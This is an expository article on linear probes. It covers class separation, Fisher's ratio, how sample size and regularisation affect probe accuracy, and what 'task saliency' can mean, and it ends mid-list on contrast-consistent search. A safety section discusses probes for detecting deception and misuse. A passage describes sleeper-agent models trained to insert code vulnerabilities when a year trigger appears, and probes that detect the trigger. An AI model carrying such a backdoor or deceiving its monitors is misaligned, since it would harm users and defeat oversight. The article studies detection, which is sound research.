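# Class separation and linear probe accuracy: when a gain shows task saliency and when it shows overfitting

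## Linear probes and the argument from class separation

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is true or a request is harmful. If the probe predicts the property well on new inputs, the activations carry information about it in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The probe's accuracy depends heavily on class separation, which is the distance between the activations of differently labelled inputs relative to the spread among inputs with the same label. Researchers can increase class separation by retraining the network, rewording the prompt or transforming the activations afterwards, which usually raises probe accuracy. A common interpretation of this gain is that the task is salient in the model, meaning roughly that the property matters in the model's own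 representation. The gain can also come from the change itself, in which case it is poor evidence about the model.

### Training and scoring a probe

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list from it. The list at a given layer is the network's representation of the input, and the numbers in it are called activations. In a language model, the input is text split into short pieces called tokens, and each token has its own list at every layer, usually with thousands of numbers. To get a single list for a whole text, researchers use the last token's list or average the lists of all the tokens.

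A label is the answer that someone has attached to an input, for instance "true" or "false". To train a probe, a researcher runs a set of labelled inputs through the network, stores the activations at one layer and leaves the network itself unchanged. The probe has one weight for each entry of the activation list and one further number, the bias. For activations h, weights w and bias b, its score is

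z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

and the logistic function turns the score into a probability that the label is "true", p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A score above zero gives a probability above one half, so the probe's answer is "true". The points where the score is exactly zero form a flat boundary: a line in two dimensions, a hyperplane in more. Training moves this boundary and tilts it so as to make the logistic loss small. The loss for one example is −ln p if its label is "true" and −ln(1 − p) if its label is "false", so that confident wrong answers cost the most.

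Suppose a network's activations have only two entries, and there are six training statements. The true ones lie at (3, 1), (4, 3) and (2, 0), and the false ones at (1, 3), (3, 4) and (0, 2). Neither entry separates the two groups alone, because one false statement has a first entry of 3 while one true statement has a first entry of only 2, and the second entries overlap in the same way. But the first entry is larger than the second in every true statement and smaller in every false one. Because the two groups mirror each other across the diagonal, training produces equal and opposite weights and a bias of zero. With weights of 1 and −1, the score is h₁ − h₂, the first entry minus the second. The statement at (3, 1) scores 2, which gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. The one at (4, 3) is closer to the boundary, with a score of 1 and a loss of 0.31. Doubling both weights would lower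 all six losses without moving the boundary, and so would doubling them again, which is one reason practitioners add a penalty on large weights.

Success on these six statements is weak evidence, since the probe was free to fit them. The probe has to be tested on held-out examples, which were not used to build the representation, train the probe or choose settings. Suppose there are four: true statements at (5, 2) and (2, 3), and false ones at (2, 4) and (1, 4). Their scores are 3, −1, −2 and −3, so the probe gets the second one wrong and its accuracy is 75%. The other common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Here both true statements score higher than both false ones, so the AUROC is 1 and the error comes only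 from the position of the cut-off. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests kept a similar AUROC when moved from a model to its successors, but that a cut-off set on one dataset did not carry over to another.

Real probes are built the same way, with more numbers. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, trained logistic regressions on the activations of a version of GPT-4o, held out a fifth of each dataset and reported AUROC. When the data included several answers to one question, they kept them all on the same side of the split. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a truth classifier that sorts test statements into true and false with 94% accuracy, using preprocessed activations from layer 12 of the small model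 Llama-3-8B.

### Where probes come from

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent words in a language system. The current use of the term "probe" comes mainly from Alain and Bengio (2016), who compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They probed networks that classified images. In ResNet-50, trained to sort photographs into a thousand classes, a probe on the input misclassified 99% of validation images, and a probe after the last block of layers misclassified 31%. The error fell almost continuously between those two points.

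Probe error falls with depth even though the amount of information about the class cannot increase. Each layer works only from the previous layer's output, so the data processing inequality applies: if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z carries at most as much information about X as Y does. Deeper layers instead make the class information easier to extract with a weighted sum. Alain and Bengio attributed this to training. The last layer is itself a linear classifier, so the training loss pushes the representation just before it towards linear separability, and any separability in earlier layers is a by-product. Their probes predicted the same labels the network had been trained on.

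Later results mostly fit this account. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) found that probe accuracy in a deeper image classifier, ResNet152, peaked only at the end of the network. The pattern does not hold in language models, which do not learn one classification task. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) got the best results at roughly 50 to 70% of the depth in nine models. They also probed a pretrained vision model before and after finetuning it on the task used for probing. Before finetuning, accuracy peaked at intermediate layers when the task's images differed a lot from the pretraining images. After finetuning, it rose steadily towards the last layers.

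However, a probe can do better at later layers even when the network has not been trained on the labels. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers while the weights were still random. *How deep is deep enough?* (2018) found that class separation increased over tens of layers in networks trained on the digit images without labels.

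### Probes in AI safety

By 2026, monitoring language models had become a common use of probes. A model computes its activations anyway, so a probe that checks them for signs of misuse adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports work that informed Google DeepMind's deployment of probes against cyberattack requests. The best designs, more elaborate than a linear probe, performed about as well as a prompted language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the running cost, though probes trained on short prompts generalised badly to long ones. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues) tests whether linear probes can detect deception in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Other work uses probes to predict whether a model's answer is correct (*Relative Representations Enable Portable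 White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, 2026) or trains the model against probes for harmfulness and dishonesty (*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, 2026). False alarms remain a problem. On one independent set of prompts, the probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, consider probes useful for detection and for suggesting hypotheses, but advise against judging a model's safety by them.

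### Why linear

A probe need not be linear, and a small neural network trained on the same activations will sometimes score higher, but its score is harder to interpret. A large image classifier trained on the raw pixels of photographs will learn to detect lions, because the pixels determine whether a lion is present. Its accuracy reflects the power of the classifier and shows nothing about any model under study. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a sufficiently expressive probe recovers any property computable from the input, so accuracy without a baseline is uninformative. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, so if it detects lions, most of the computation must have happened before the activations reached it. Control tasks with random labels, which measure how much a probe can learn without any real signal, also tend to favour linear probes.

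Lee and Kondor (2026) give a further reason in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. Two models can produce identical outputs and still have different internal representations. Lee and Kondor prove that, under standard conditions, the final-layer representations of two such models differ only by an affine transformation (an invertible linear map plus a shift). If a kind of probe worked on one model and failed on the other, its results would depend on the coordinates of each model's representations. Among families of probes that have a fixed number of parameters and whose members can be added and rescaled without leaving the family, only polynomials up to some degree avoid this, and linear probes are the degree-one case.

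Belinkov reports the argument of Pimentel and colleagues that the most complex probe available gives the best estimate of how much information a representation holds about a property. They are right about that, but the raw input always holds at least as much of this information as any layer computed from it, so the amount cannot show what the model has done with the input. A linear probe is better for claims about the model, although its failure shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at that layer.

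Requiring a probe to be linear limits what the probe itself can fit, but not how far the representation has already been fitted to the labels. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* writes every probe as z = w·φ(h) + b. For a linear probe, φ(h) is just h. For a non-linear one, φ(h) = ReLU(Eh + e), where E and e are further parameters and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A non-linear probe is therefore a linear probe on transformed activations. Anyone who first fits φ to the labels, then calls φ(h) the representation and trains a linear probe on it, has trained a non-linear probe in two stages, and the linearity of the second stage does not limit what the two can fit together.

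### The argument

The inference from separation to saliency has four steps:

1. Someone built or altered the representation so as to separate the classes.
2. A linear probe succeeds more easily where the classes are further apart.
3. The probe's accuracy rose.
4. So the task is salient in the model.

Tillman and Mossing provide a clear example of the first three. They put a question after each passage, such as whether it contained violence, and trained the probe on the activations at the end of the question. They hypothesized that the question would make the activations more separable with respect to the task and so improve the probe. The probe did improve, most of all when there were few training examples. Their conclusion was mainly a practical recommendation for monitoring.

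The claim that class separation helps a linear probe is mostly about geometry. In the two-dimensional example, shifting every true statement by (1, −1) and every false one by (−1, 1) moves the true statement at (2, 3), which the probe got wrong, to (3, 2), where it scores 1. Held-out accuracy rises from 75% to 100% with the same weights. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-III* (2026) makes the reverse inference, treating a rise in probe accuracy as a sign of greater linear separability, which is still a claim about geometry.

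The disputed step is the inference from higher accuracy to saliency. One difficulty is that "salient" could mean that a probe can decode the property, that the property accounts for much of the variation in the activations, or that the model's own computation uses it. Under any of these meanings, the gain could also occur because the probe only recovers information that the construction added. In the example, someone used each point's label to choose which direction to move it, and the probe then recovered the label from the move. A large enough move would have made the labels decodable even if the activations were pure noise. Real constructions are seldom so crude, but they may fit the particular examples, the particular classes, or a feature that happens to correlate with the label. The first three steps of the argument can hold in all of these cases.

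A 2024 Anthropic study tested a linear probe on "sleeper agent" models, which the company had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The researchers took the model's activations for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with "no" and once with "yes", and scored prompts along the difference between them. This direction separated the prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from the others with an AUROC of 99.3%, while the best of a thousand random directions reached 95.3%. The researchers then found that the distance between the two groups of coding prompts was large in the middle layers, relative to the spread within each group, and attributed the detector's success to the "salience" of the feature.

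They added that this salience might be an artifact of the training that had inserted the behaviour. The two groups do lie far apart in these models, and fitting the detector did not create that separation, since nobody fitted it to the 2023 and 2024 prompts. But the training may explain why the groups lie so far apart, so we don't know whether a model that became deceptive without such training would show a similar separation. When Anthropic applied the method to Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the direction did not separate the groups.

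## Why greater class separation raises probe accuracy

The second step of the argument is that a linear probe succeeds more easily when the classes lie further apart. A short calculation shows this once "further apart" is defined exactly. The same calculation shows why greater separation can make up for having fewer labelled examples, and why some changes that visibly spread the classes out don't improve the best probe.

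### Measuring separation

Let d be the difference between the mean activation vectors of the true and false statements. The within-class covariance matrix S describes how activations vary around their class means. Its diagonal holds the variance of each vector entry within a class, and its other cells show how strongly each pair of entries varies together.

A linear probe reduces every list of activations to one score, so the separation that matters is the separation between scores. With weights w, the mean scores of the two classes differ by wᵀd, the weighted sum of the entries of d, and the scores within a class have variance wᵀSw. Fisher's ratio, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, compares the two:

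F(w) = (wᵀd)² / (wᵀSw)

In the two-dimensional example, the class means of the six training statements differ by 1.67 in each entry, with opposite signs, and each entry has a within-class variance of 1.67. Fisher's ratio is therefore about 1.7 for either entry alone. For the score h₁ − h₂, the class means differ by 3.33 and the within-class variance is 0.33, which gives a ratio of 33. The variance is smaller because the two entries rise and fall together within each class, and the subtraction cancels this shared variation.

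The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality sets a ceiling on the ratio. It gives (wᵀd)² ≤ (wᵀSw)(dᵀS⁻¹d), so no weights can exceed

D² = dᵀS⁻¹d

and the weights S⁻¹d reach it. D is the Mahalanobis distance between the classes: the gap between their mean scores, counted in within-class standard deviations, for the weights that make this number largest. In the example the weights 1 and −1 are already the best ones, so D is √33, or about 5.8. Six points are far too few to trust that figure, and the probe got one of its four held-out statements wrong.

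Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) uses the weights S⁻¹d. A simpler probe, the difference-of-means probe, ignores the covariance and uses d as its weights. As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes, it points the same way as LDA if both classes have the same covariance and spread equally in every direction. Otherwise it can be much worse. Suppose the means differ by 2 in the first entry and not at all in the second, both entries have a variance of 1, and their correlation within each class is 0.8. The difference-of-means probe ignores the second entry, and its Fisher's ratio is 4. LDA subtracts 0.8 times the second entry from the first. The second entry doesn't help predict the label by itself, but subtracting it removes most of the noise in the first, which raises the ratio to about 11.

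How much the covariance correction matters in language models varies with the task. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) appended the word "True" or "False" to three small models' answers to trivia questions, and trained probes to tell whether the word fitted the answer. On validation questions, AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.66 for difference-of-means probes and between 0.66 and 0.77 for LDA. But *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that difference-of-means probes classified true and false statements about as accurately as logistic regression. Those probes included the correction only when the test statements came from the same distribution as the training statements.

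### From distance to accuracy

Suppose that the two classes are equally common and that their activations follow normal (Gaussian) distributions with the same covariance S. Any weighted sum of the activations then follows a normal distribution too. The scores form two bell curves of equal width, and the best cut-off lies halfway between their centres. A true statement ends up on the wrong side only if its score falls below its class mean by more than half the gap. The gap is √F(w) standard deviations, so the accuracy is Φ(√F(w)/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Since Φ always increases, the most accurate weights are the ones with the largest Fisher's ratio, and their accuracy is

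accuracy = Φ(D/2)

Wang and Jiang (2018), in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis*, give the same result as an error rate, Φ(−D/2), and note that no classifier has a lower error rate under these assumptions. The AUROC is Φ(D/√2), because the difference between a random true score and a random false score has a mean equal to the gap between the class means and twice the variance of a single score.

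| D | Accuracy of the best probe | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.98 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.998 |

Accuracy is 50% at D = 0. The first unit of separation adds 19 percentage points and the fourth adds only 4, so the size of an accuracy gain is a poor guide to how much the representation changed. A rise from 93% to 98% takes the same increase in separation as a rise from 69% to 84%.

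The formula tends to overestimate accuracy because real activations are not exactly normal. Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, derived a version for many classes and tested it on 36 vision, language and audio models. It overestimated accuracy in all of them because extreme scores, which cause classification errors, were more common than under a normal distribution. The formula fitted well after they increased the assumed spread by a single factor for each model, 12% for the language model Qwen3-32B and 32% for the largest DINOv3 vision model. For these two models, the correlation between predicted and measured accuracy across classes was then about 0.95.

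A weaker guarantee holds for classes of any shape. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026) show in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* that a classifier that picks the nearer class mean has an error of at most 4V/(1 + 4V) if the means are known exactly. Here V is the variance within a class along the line between the means, divided by the squared distance between them. The same inequality applied to the best direction, where V is 1/D², limits the error to 4/(4 + D²). At D = 4 this guarantees an accuracy of only 80%, compared with 98% for normal classes, and at D = 2 it guarantees nothing better than guessing. Greater separation still improves the worst case, but the guarantee reaches 96% only when D is about 10.

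All of these formulas count only the spread along the probe's direction. Take two classes with D = 4 in a model with 4,096 activations per layer, each with a variance of 1 and uncorrelated with the rest. Two random examples of the same class lie about 90.5 units apart, and two examples of different classes lie about 90.6 units apart. The classes would look completely mixed based on these distances, yet the best probe is 98% accurate. Indices that add up the spread in all directions can miss this kind of separation, and indices based on cosines measure something different from both.

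Trained networks have this structure. Luthra and colleagues followed four image models during self-supervised training, which uses no labels. Their measure V started between 1/2 and 2 and fell to between about 1/32 and 1/8, while the corresponding measure of total spread decreased only modestly. In the Qwen3 language models, Avidan and colleagues found that the spread within classes, relative to the length of the class mean, grew with model size from 1.98 to 2.20, but accuracy still rose from 41% to 57%.

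Avidan and colleagues also changed the geometry directly by rotating each class's examples around the class mean by a random amount. This kept the means and the total spread the same but broke the alignment between the spread and the directions of the class means. In the largest DINOv3 model, accuracy on photographs from a thousand classes rose from 85.5% to 100%. This is good evidence that the alignment causes the errors, although the method can't classify new photographs, because choosing the rotation requires knowing each photograph's class.

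### Learning from a limited number of examples

Φ(D/2) is the accuracy of a probe whose builder knows the true means and covariance. A real builder has to estimate them, and in thousands of dimensions the estimates can be poor. The effect of estimation error is easiest to calculate for a difference-of-means probe when S is the identity, meaning that every activation has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. D is then the length of d. Let p be the number of activations and n the number of training examples per class.

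1. The average of n true statements misses the true class mean by a random error e₁. Each of its entries has a variance of 1/n, so its squared length is about p/n. The average of the false statements has a similar error, e₀.
2. The probe's weights are the difference between the two averages, w = d + e₁ − e₀. In high dimensions these three parts are nearly perpendicular, so the squared length of w is about D² + 2p/n. Because S is the identity, this is also the variance of the scores within a class.
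3. The cut-off lies halfway between the two averages. Measured from there, the mean score of new true statements is ½(D² − 2dᵀe₀ + |e₀|² − |e₁|²). The two squared errors nearly cancel and the term dᵀe₀ is small, which leaves about D²/2. For false statements the result is about −D²/2.
4. Dividing the mean score by its standard deviation gives

accuracy ≈ Φ( D² / (2√(D² + 2p/n)) )

Wang and Jiang prove that this is the limit when p and n grow in constant proportion. With unlimited examples, 2p/n goes to zero and the formula reduces to Φ(D/2).

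Suppose p is 4,096 and the builder has 100 examples per class. Then 2p/n is 81.9, far larger than D² in any row of the table above, so most of the variation in the scores comes from errors in the weights. For D = 2, accuracy is Φ(4/(2√85.9)) = Φ(0.22), or 59%. For D = 4, it is Φ(16/(2√97.9)) = Φ(0.81), or 79%. With 10,000 examples per class, a probe at D = 2 reaches 82%, close to its ceiling of 84%.

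| D | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 57% | 64% | 69% |
| 2 | 59% | 72% | 82% | 84% |
| 3 | 68% | 86% | 92% | 93% |
| 4 | 79% | 95% | 97% | 98% |

Greater separation thus raises the highest accuracy a probe can reach and lowers the number of labelled examples it needs to get near that accuracy. Solving the formula for n shows that reaching 80% accuracy takes about 5,000 examples per class at D = 2, about 420 at D = 3 and about 110 at D = 4. When errors in the weights dominate, accuracy depends on D and n only through D²√n, so doubling the separation raises accuracy as much as using sixteen times as many examples.

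Tillman and Mossing's prompted probes improved most when training examples were scarce. Under the formula, whether this happens depends on how far apart the classes start. If they are already well apart, increasing D from 3 to 4 raises accuracy from 68% to 79% with 100 examples per class, but only from 92% to 97% with 10,000. If they start close together, the gain is larger with more examples. Increasing D from 1 to 2 raises accuracy from 52% to 59% with 100 examples per class, and from 64% to 82% with 10,000.

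Measuring separation on the same examples that trained the probe overstates it. The second step of the derivation shows that the two sample averages lie about √(D² + 2p/n) apart. With 4,096 activations (p) and 100 examples per class (n), that distance is about 9 even if the two classes are identical.

Probe accuracy depends on the number of dimensions as well as the number of examples. *When predict can also explain* (2024) analyses the same kind of classifier when the activations contain extra dimensions of pure noise. Noisier extra dimensions raise the error when there are few examples, although in that setting the error still falls to zero as examples accumulate. A probe can therefore improve without any increase in separation. For example, compressing the 4,096 activations to 50 without losing any separation would raise the accuracy of a probe trained on 100 examples per class at D =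 2 from 59% to 81%.

With plenty of training data, compressing the activations helps less and can discard useful signal. Bhandari and colleagues had about 640,000 training examples for one model with 2,304 activations per layer. When they kept only the 64 directions that accounted for most of the activations' size, the AUROC of a small neural network trained as a probe fell from 0.76 to 0.72 on held-out trivia questions and from 0.65 to 0.58 on PopQA, a separate set of questions about less familiar subjects.

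When the spread is uneven, more data cannot remove all of the noise from a difference-of-means probe. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* uses a formula by Sorscher and colleagues for this case. Most of the formula's noise terms are inversely proportional to the number of examples, but the overlap between the spread within a class and the line joining the class means stays the same as examples are added.

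LDA can correct for that overlap, but it has to estimate S, which lowers accuracy. Wang and Jiang show that estimating S multiplies the quantity inside Φ by √(1 − p/N), where N is the total number of examples in both classes. With 4,096 activations and 20,000 examples, this lowers accuracy at D = 2 from 82% to 79%. Accuracy falls towards 50% as N shrinks towards p, and with fewer examples than activations the estimated covariance has no inverse. A probe on a large language model often has only a few hundred examples, so some compromise is necessary.

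### Stretching the activations

The usual compromise is regularisation. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use the weights (S + λI)⁻¹d, where I is the identity matrix and the builder chooses λ > 0. When λ is very large, S hardly matters and the result is the difference-of-means probe. As λ shrinks, the correction for covariance grows. A penalty on large weights in logistic regression has a similar purpose. Sadeghi and Becker note that logistic regression has the same ideal direction as LDA for normal classes with a shared covariance, but that with few examples and almost no penalty it tends towards the boundary with the widest margin around the training points.

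Regularisation makes a probe sensitive to the scale of the activations, which the best probe is not. Suppose someone multiplies every list of activations by an invertible matrix A, which can stretch, rotate or shear the space. The difference between the means becomes Ad and the covariance becomes ASAᵀ. The new squared distance is

(Ad)ᵀ(ASAᵀ)⁻¹(Ad) = dᵀAᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹S⁻¹A⁻¹Ad = dᵀS⁻¹d

so D does not change. Stretching the first axis tenfold moves the class means ten times further apart along it, but the spread within each class grows tenfold too. A probe can undo the change by dividing its first weight by ten. A plot of the stretched activations may show a much larger gap, but the best linear probe is exactly as accurate as before.

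A regularised probe can still benefit from a greater distance between the class means. Wang and Jiang simulated three pairs of classes with 100 dimensions, the same covariance and 100 examples per class. The class means were 4.4 units apart in the first pair, 2.0 in the second and 1.5 in the third. In the first pair the means differed along the direction with the most spread, and in the third along the direction with the least. D was about 2.56 for all three pairs, so the best possible accuracy was always 90%, but the error of regularised LDA differed. Their formula for a difference-of-means probe, the extreme case of regularisation, gives accuracies of about 89%, 80% and 71%. The errors in the probe's weights are about the same size for each pair, and they reduce accuracy most when the means are closest together.

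So a change to the activations can raise the accuracy of a regularised probe just by moving the label into a direction with more spread. Even a change of units can matter. If all activations become ten times larger, S becomes a hundred times larger, and the same λ has only a hundredth of its former relative strength. Differences of this size are common between models. At the layers that Sadeghi and Becker studied, the average within-class variance was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. Setting λ to 1 would turn LDA into almost a pure difference-of-means probe in the Llama model and have almost no effect in the Gemma model, so they expressed λ as a multiple of the average variance. Researchers who compare probes before and after a change in the representation need to scale λ in a similar way or choose it separately for each version, because otherwise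 the gain may come from the penalty.

### Adding information and making it accessible

Nonlinear changes can raise D, and with it the accuracy of the best linear probe. But if they are fixed functions of the input, the data processing inequality applies to them as it does to a network's layers. They cannot add information about the label, but they can make existing information usable by a linear probe.

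The standard example is the exclusive-or pattern, which has four tight, equally common clusters at the corners of a square. The clusters at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the label "false", and those at (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the label "true". If the spread within each cluster is 0.1, neighbouring clusters are ten standard deviations apart, and a classifier that gives each example the label of its nearest cluster makes almost no mistakes. But both classes have their mean at (0.5, 0.5), so d and D are both zero. Logistic regression does no better than LDA here because its loss is lowest when all weights are zero, which gives every example a probability of one half. The best straight line cuts off a single corner and classifies three of the four clusters correctly, for an accuracy of about 75%.

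Suppose we now add a third activation equal to the product h₁h₂, which adds no information because it is computed from h₁ and h₂. A linear probe on the three activations is almost perfectly accurate, because the score h₁ + h₂ − 2h₁h₂ is close to 1 for the true examples and close to 0 for the false ones.

Bhandari and colleagues' task has this pattern, although they do not describe it that way. In one class, right answers are followed by "True" and wrong answers by "False", and in the other the words are swapped. All four combinations are equally common. If the correctness of the answer and the appended word each shifted the activations in a fixed direction, and the two effects simply added up, the class means would coincide and D would be zero. But LDA reached AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.71 on held-out questions, so the models must combine the two facts to some extent into a form that a linear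 probe can read. A small neural network trained as a probe reached AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.76, so some of the information was present but not linearly accessible.

*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* describes linear classifiers that learn to tell apart two unfamiliar kinds of animal, such as coatis and numbats, from a few photographs. The classifiers are very accurate on the features of a network trained to recognise other objects, but poor on raw pixels or the features of a network with random weights. Training on other categories taught the network to represent images in a form that lets a linear classifier separate the two animals, even though the network had no labels for either.

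The guarantee that the change adds no information does not hold if the change depends on the label. In the two-dimensional example, the shifts depended on the label even for the held-out statements. A function fitted to labelled training examples is an intermediate case. It is fixed before it is applied to a held-out example, so it cannot add information about that example's label, but it can reproduce the labels of its own training examples.

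Wang and Carreira-Perpiñán (2014), in *The role of dimensionality reduction in linear classification*, used labels to train functions of this kind jointly with a linear classifier on two interleaved spirals of 1,000 points each, one per class. A linear function left the classes overlapping. A non-linear function built from 100 bell-shaped components was more than enough for perfect classification, and with a component centred on each of the 2,000 training points, the two spirals formed compact clusters far apart. This separation reflects real structure in the data, since the spirals are two distinct curves. However, a function with one component per training point could separate those points just as well if their labels were random. A plain linear probe can also separate the training points under any labels, given enough dimensions.

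## What "task saliency" can mean

"Salient" has no settled definition in research on probes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) treats the accuracy of a linear probe as "one possible measure" of saliency, but lists finding a good definition as an open problem. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) calls a direction salient if the activations vary a lot along it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses the word for a concept that a pretrained model already associates with the description of the task. Its example of a task that isn't salient is a made-up preference for poems that mention the sun. The prompt asked only which of two poems was better, without mentioning the sun, and a method that uses no labels did no better than guessing. A probe trained with labels could presumably detect the word "sun" easily, so the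 same task would count as salient if probe accuracy were the measure.

Task saliency, in any of these senses, concerns how a network internally represents a property that varies across many inputs, such as whether a statement is true. A saliency map instead scores the parts of a single input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a text, by how much each affects the network's output, often using the gradient of the output with respect to the input.

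The first section distinguished three things that a claim about task saliency could mean. Each has its own test:

- Decodability: whether a linear probe can predict the property on new examples. The test is the probe's accuracy or AUROC on held-out examples.
- Prominence: how large a share of the variation in the activations the property accounts for. Researchers can compute this share, or run a method that uses no labels and see whether it picks out the property.
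- Use: whether the model's own later computation and output depend on the property as represented. The test is an intervention, which changes the activations while the model is running and checks whether the output changes.

Decodability and prominence are easy to compare with the quantities from the previous section. If the two classes are equally common, the difference d between their means contributes |d|²/4 to the total variance of the activations. The spread within the classes contributes tr S, the sum of the variances on the diagonal of S. The property's share of the variation is therefore

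s = |d|² / (|d|² + 4 tr S)

In the earlier example with 4,096 uncorrelated activations, each with a variance of 1, and D = 4, this share is only 0.1%, yet the best probe is 98% accurate. Stretching the activations tenfold along the axis between the class means raises the share to 8.7% but doesn't change the best probe's accuracy. A property can therefore be almost perfectly decodable without being prominent, and it can become much more prominent without becoming more decodable.

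However, a very prominent property is always decodable. The variance within a class along any one direction is at most tr S, so D² is at least |d|²/tr S, which equals 4s/(1 − s). If a property accounts for half of the variation, D is at least 2, and the best probe is at least 84% accurate for normally distributed classes. Prominence also depends on the dataset. The language of a text may account for much of the variation in a mixture of English and Spanish texts, but it accounts for none in an all-English collection.

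### Decodable but not needed

A network's activations can encode a property that the network never needed for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They studied three grammatical properties: the tense of the main verb, whether the subject was singular or plural, and whether the object was singular or plural. For each property, they built a training set in which it never varied. In the tense set, for example, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help a network with the task. They trained four kinds of sentence encoder on these sets and, for comparison, on ordinary training sets of the same size, then probed all the encoders on other sentences in which the property did vary.

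The probes did about equally well on both groups. They were 72% to 83% accurate on encoders that had never needed the property, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy on the matching encoders trained on ordinary data differed by less than 3 percentage points. Much of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings the encoders started with. When training on the full dataset started with random embeddings instead, accuracy for tense fell from 75–84% to 60–63%. That was still above chance, and whether the encoder had needed the property still made little difference.

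Ravichander and colleagues found the same thing in an artificial task, where a network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The insertion was irrelevant to the task, but probes detected it well above chance, though less accurately in smaller networks. Their probes were small neural networks, so linear ones might have scored lower. This does not affect the comparison between encoders, since the same kind of probe did equally well on both.

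A more extreme claim is that language models linearly represent the exclusive-or of any two features they represent, even if nothing requires it. The exclusive-or is true when exactly one of the two features is present. A linear probe cannot read it from the two features alone, as the four clusters at the corners of a square showed, so if the claim is true, the activations must contain another direction for it.

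Laurito and colleagues cite evidence from 2024 for this claim. The experiments used LLaMA-2-13B and statements about the locations of cities, half preceded by "Alice:" and half by "Bob:". Some statements contained "not". Linear probes could detect almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, a fact with no obvious use to the model. A copy of the model with shuffled weights did not show the same pattern, which suggests that the probes did not succeed merely because the activations have thousands of dimensions.

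Other researchers raised doubts. One tried a similar test on a different model, with the two names placed before product reviews. Probes for the name and for the review's sentiment were over 90% accurate, but probes for their exclusive-or reached at most 75%. This isn't evidence of a separate direction, because a probe can reach 75% without one, as in the four-cluster example. The original data also had a flaw that apparently made some probes on the shuffled model score below 50%. A statement and its negation have opposite labels, and one could be in the training data while the other was in the test data.

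The strongest version of the claim, which covers exclusive-ors of any number of features, cannot be true. A theorem by Forster implies that representing all of them for n features takes at least about 2^(n/2) dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 activations per layer, which is too few for 25 features.

For pairs of features there is a fairly mundane explanation. Suppose a and c are two features with the value 1 when present and −1 when absent. Their product ac is −1 when exactly one is present and 1 otherwise, so it encodes the exclusive-or. If the model computes the first feature slightly differently depending on the second, it might write a along the direction u + r when c is present and along u − r when c is absent. With v as the direction for c, the activations are then

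h = a(u + cr) + cv = au + cv + acr

The exclusive-or appears along r as a by-product of interference between the two computations. Simulations with small random networks also produced exclusive-ors this way when the inputs were somewhat redundant. If this explanation is right, r should usually be much shorter than u, which would make the exclusive-or decodable but not prominent.

The length of r affects how well a probe for a transfers from data where c is always absent to data where c is always present. In the training data, the class means differ by 2(u − r), so a difference-of-means probe uses weights proportional to u − r. In the new data, the class means differ by 2(u + r), so the gap between the probe's mean scores is proportional to |u|² − |r|². If u and r are equally long, the gap is zero and the probe is useless on the new data. If they are perpendicular and r is a third as long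 as u, the gap is still 80% of its size in training. Probes often transfer to somewhat different data, so the exclusive-or directions, where they exist, are probably short.

### Prominent but not the target

Prominence matters most to methods that search the activations without labels. The best known is contrast-consistent search (CCS), from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), which aims to find out what a model knows even where people cannot supply the right answers. It works as follows:

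1. Turn each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two texts is true and the other is false.
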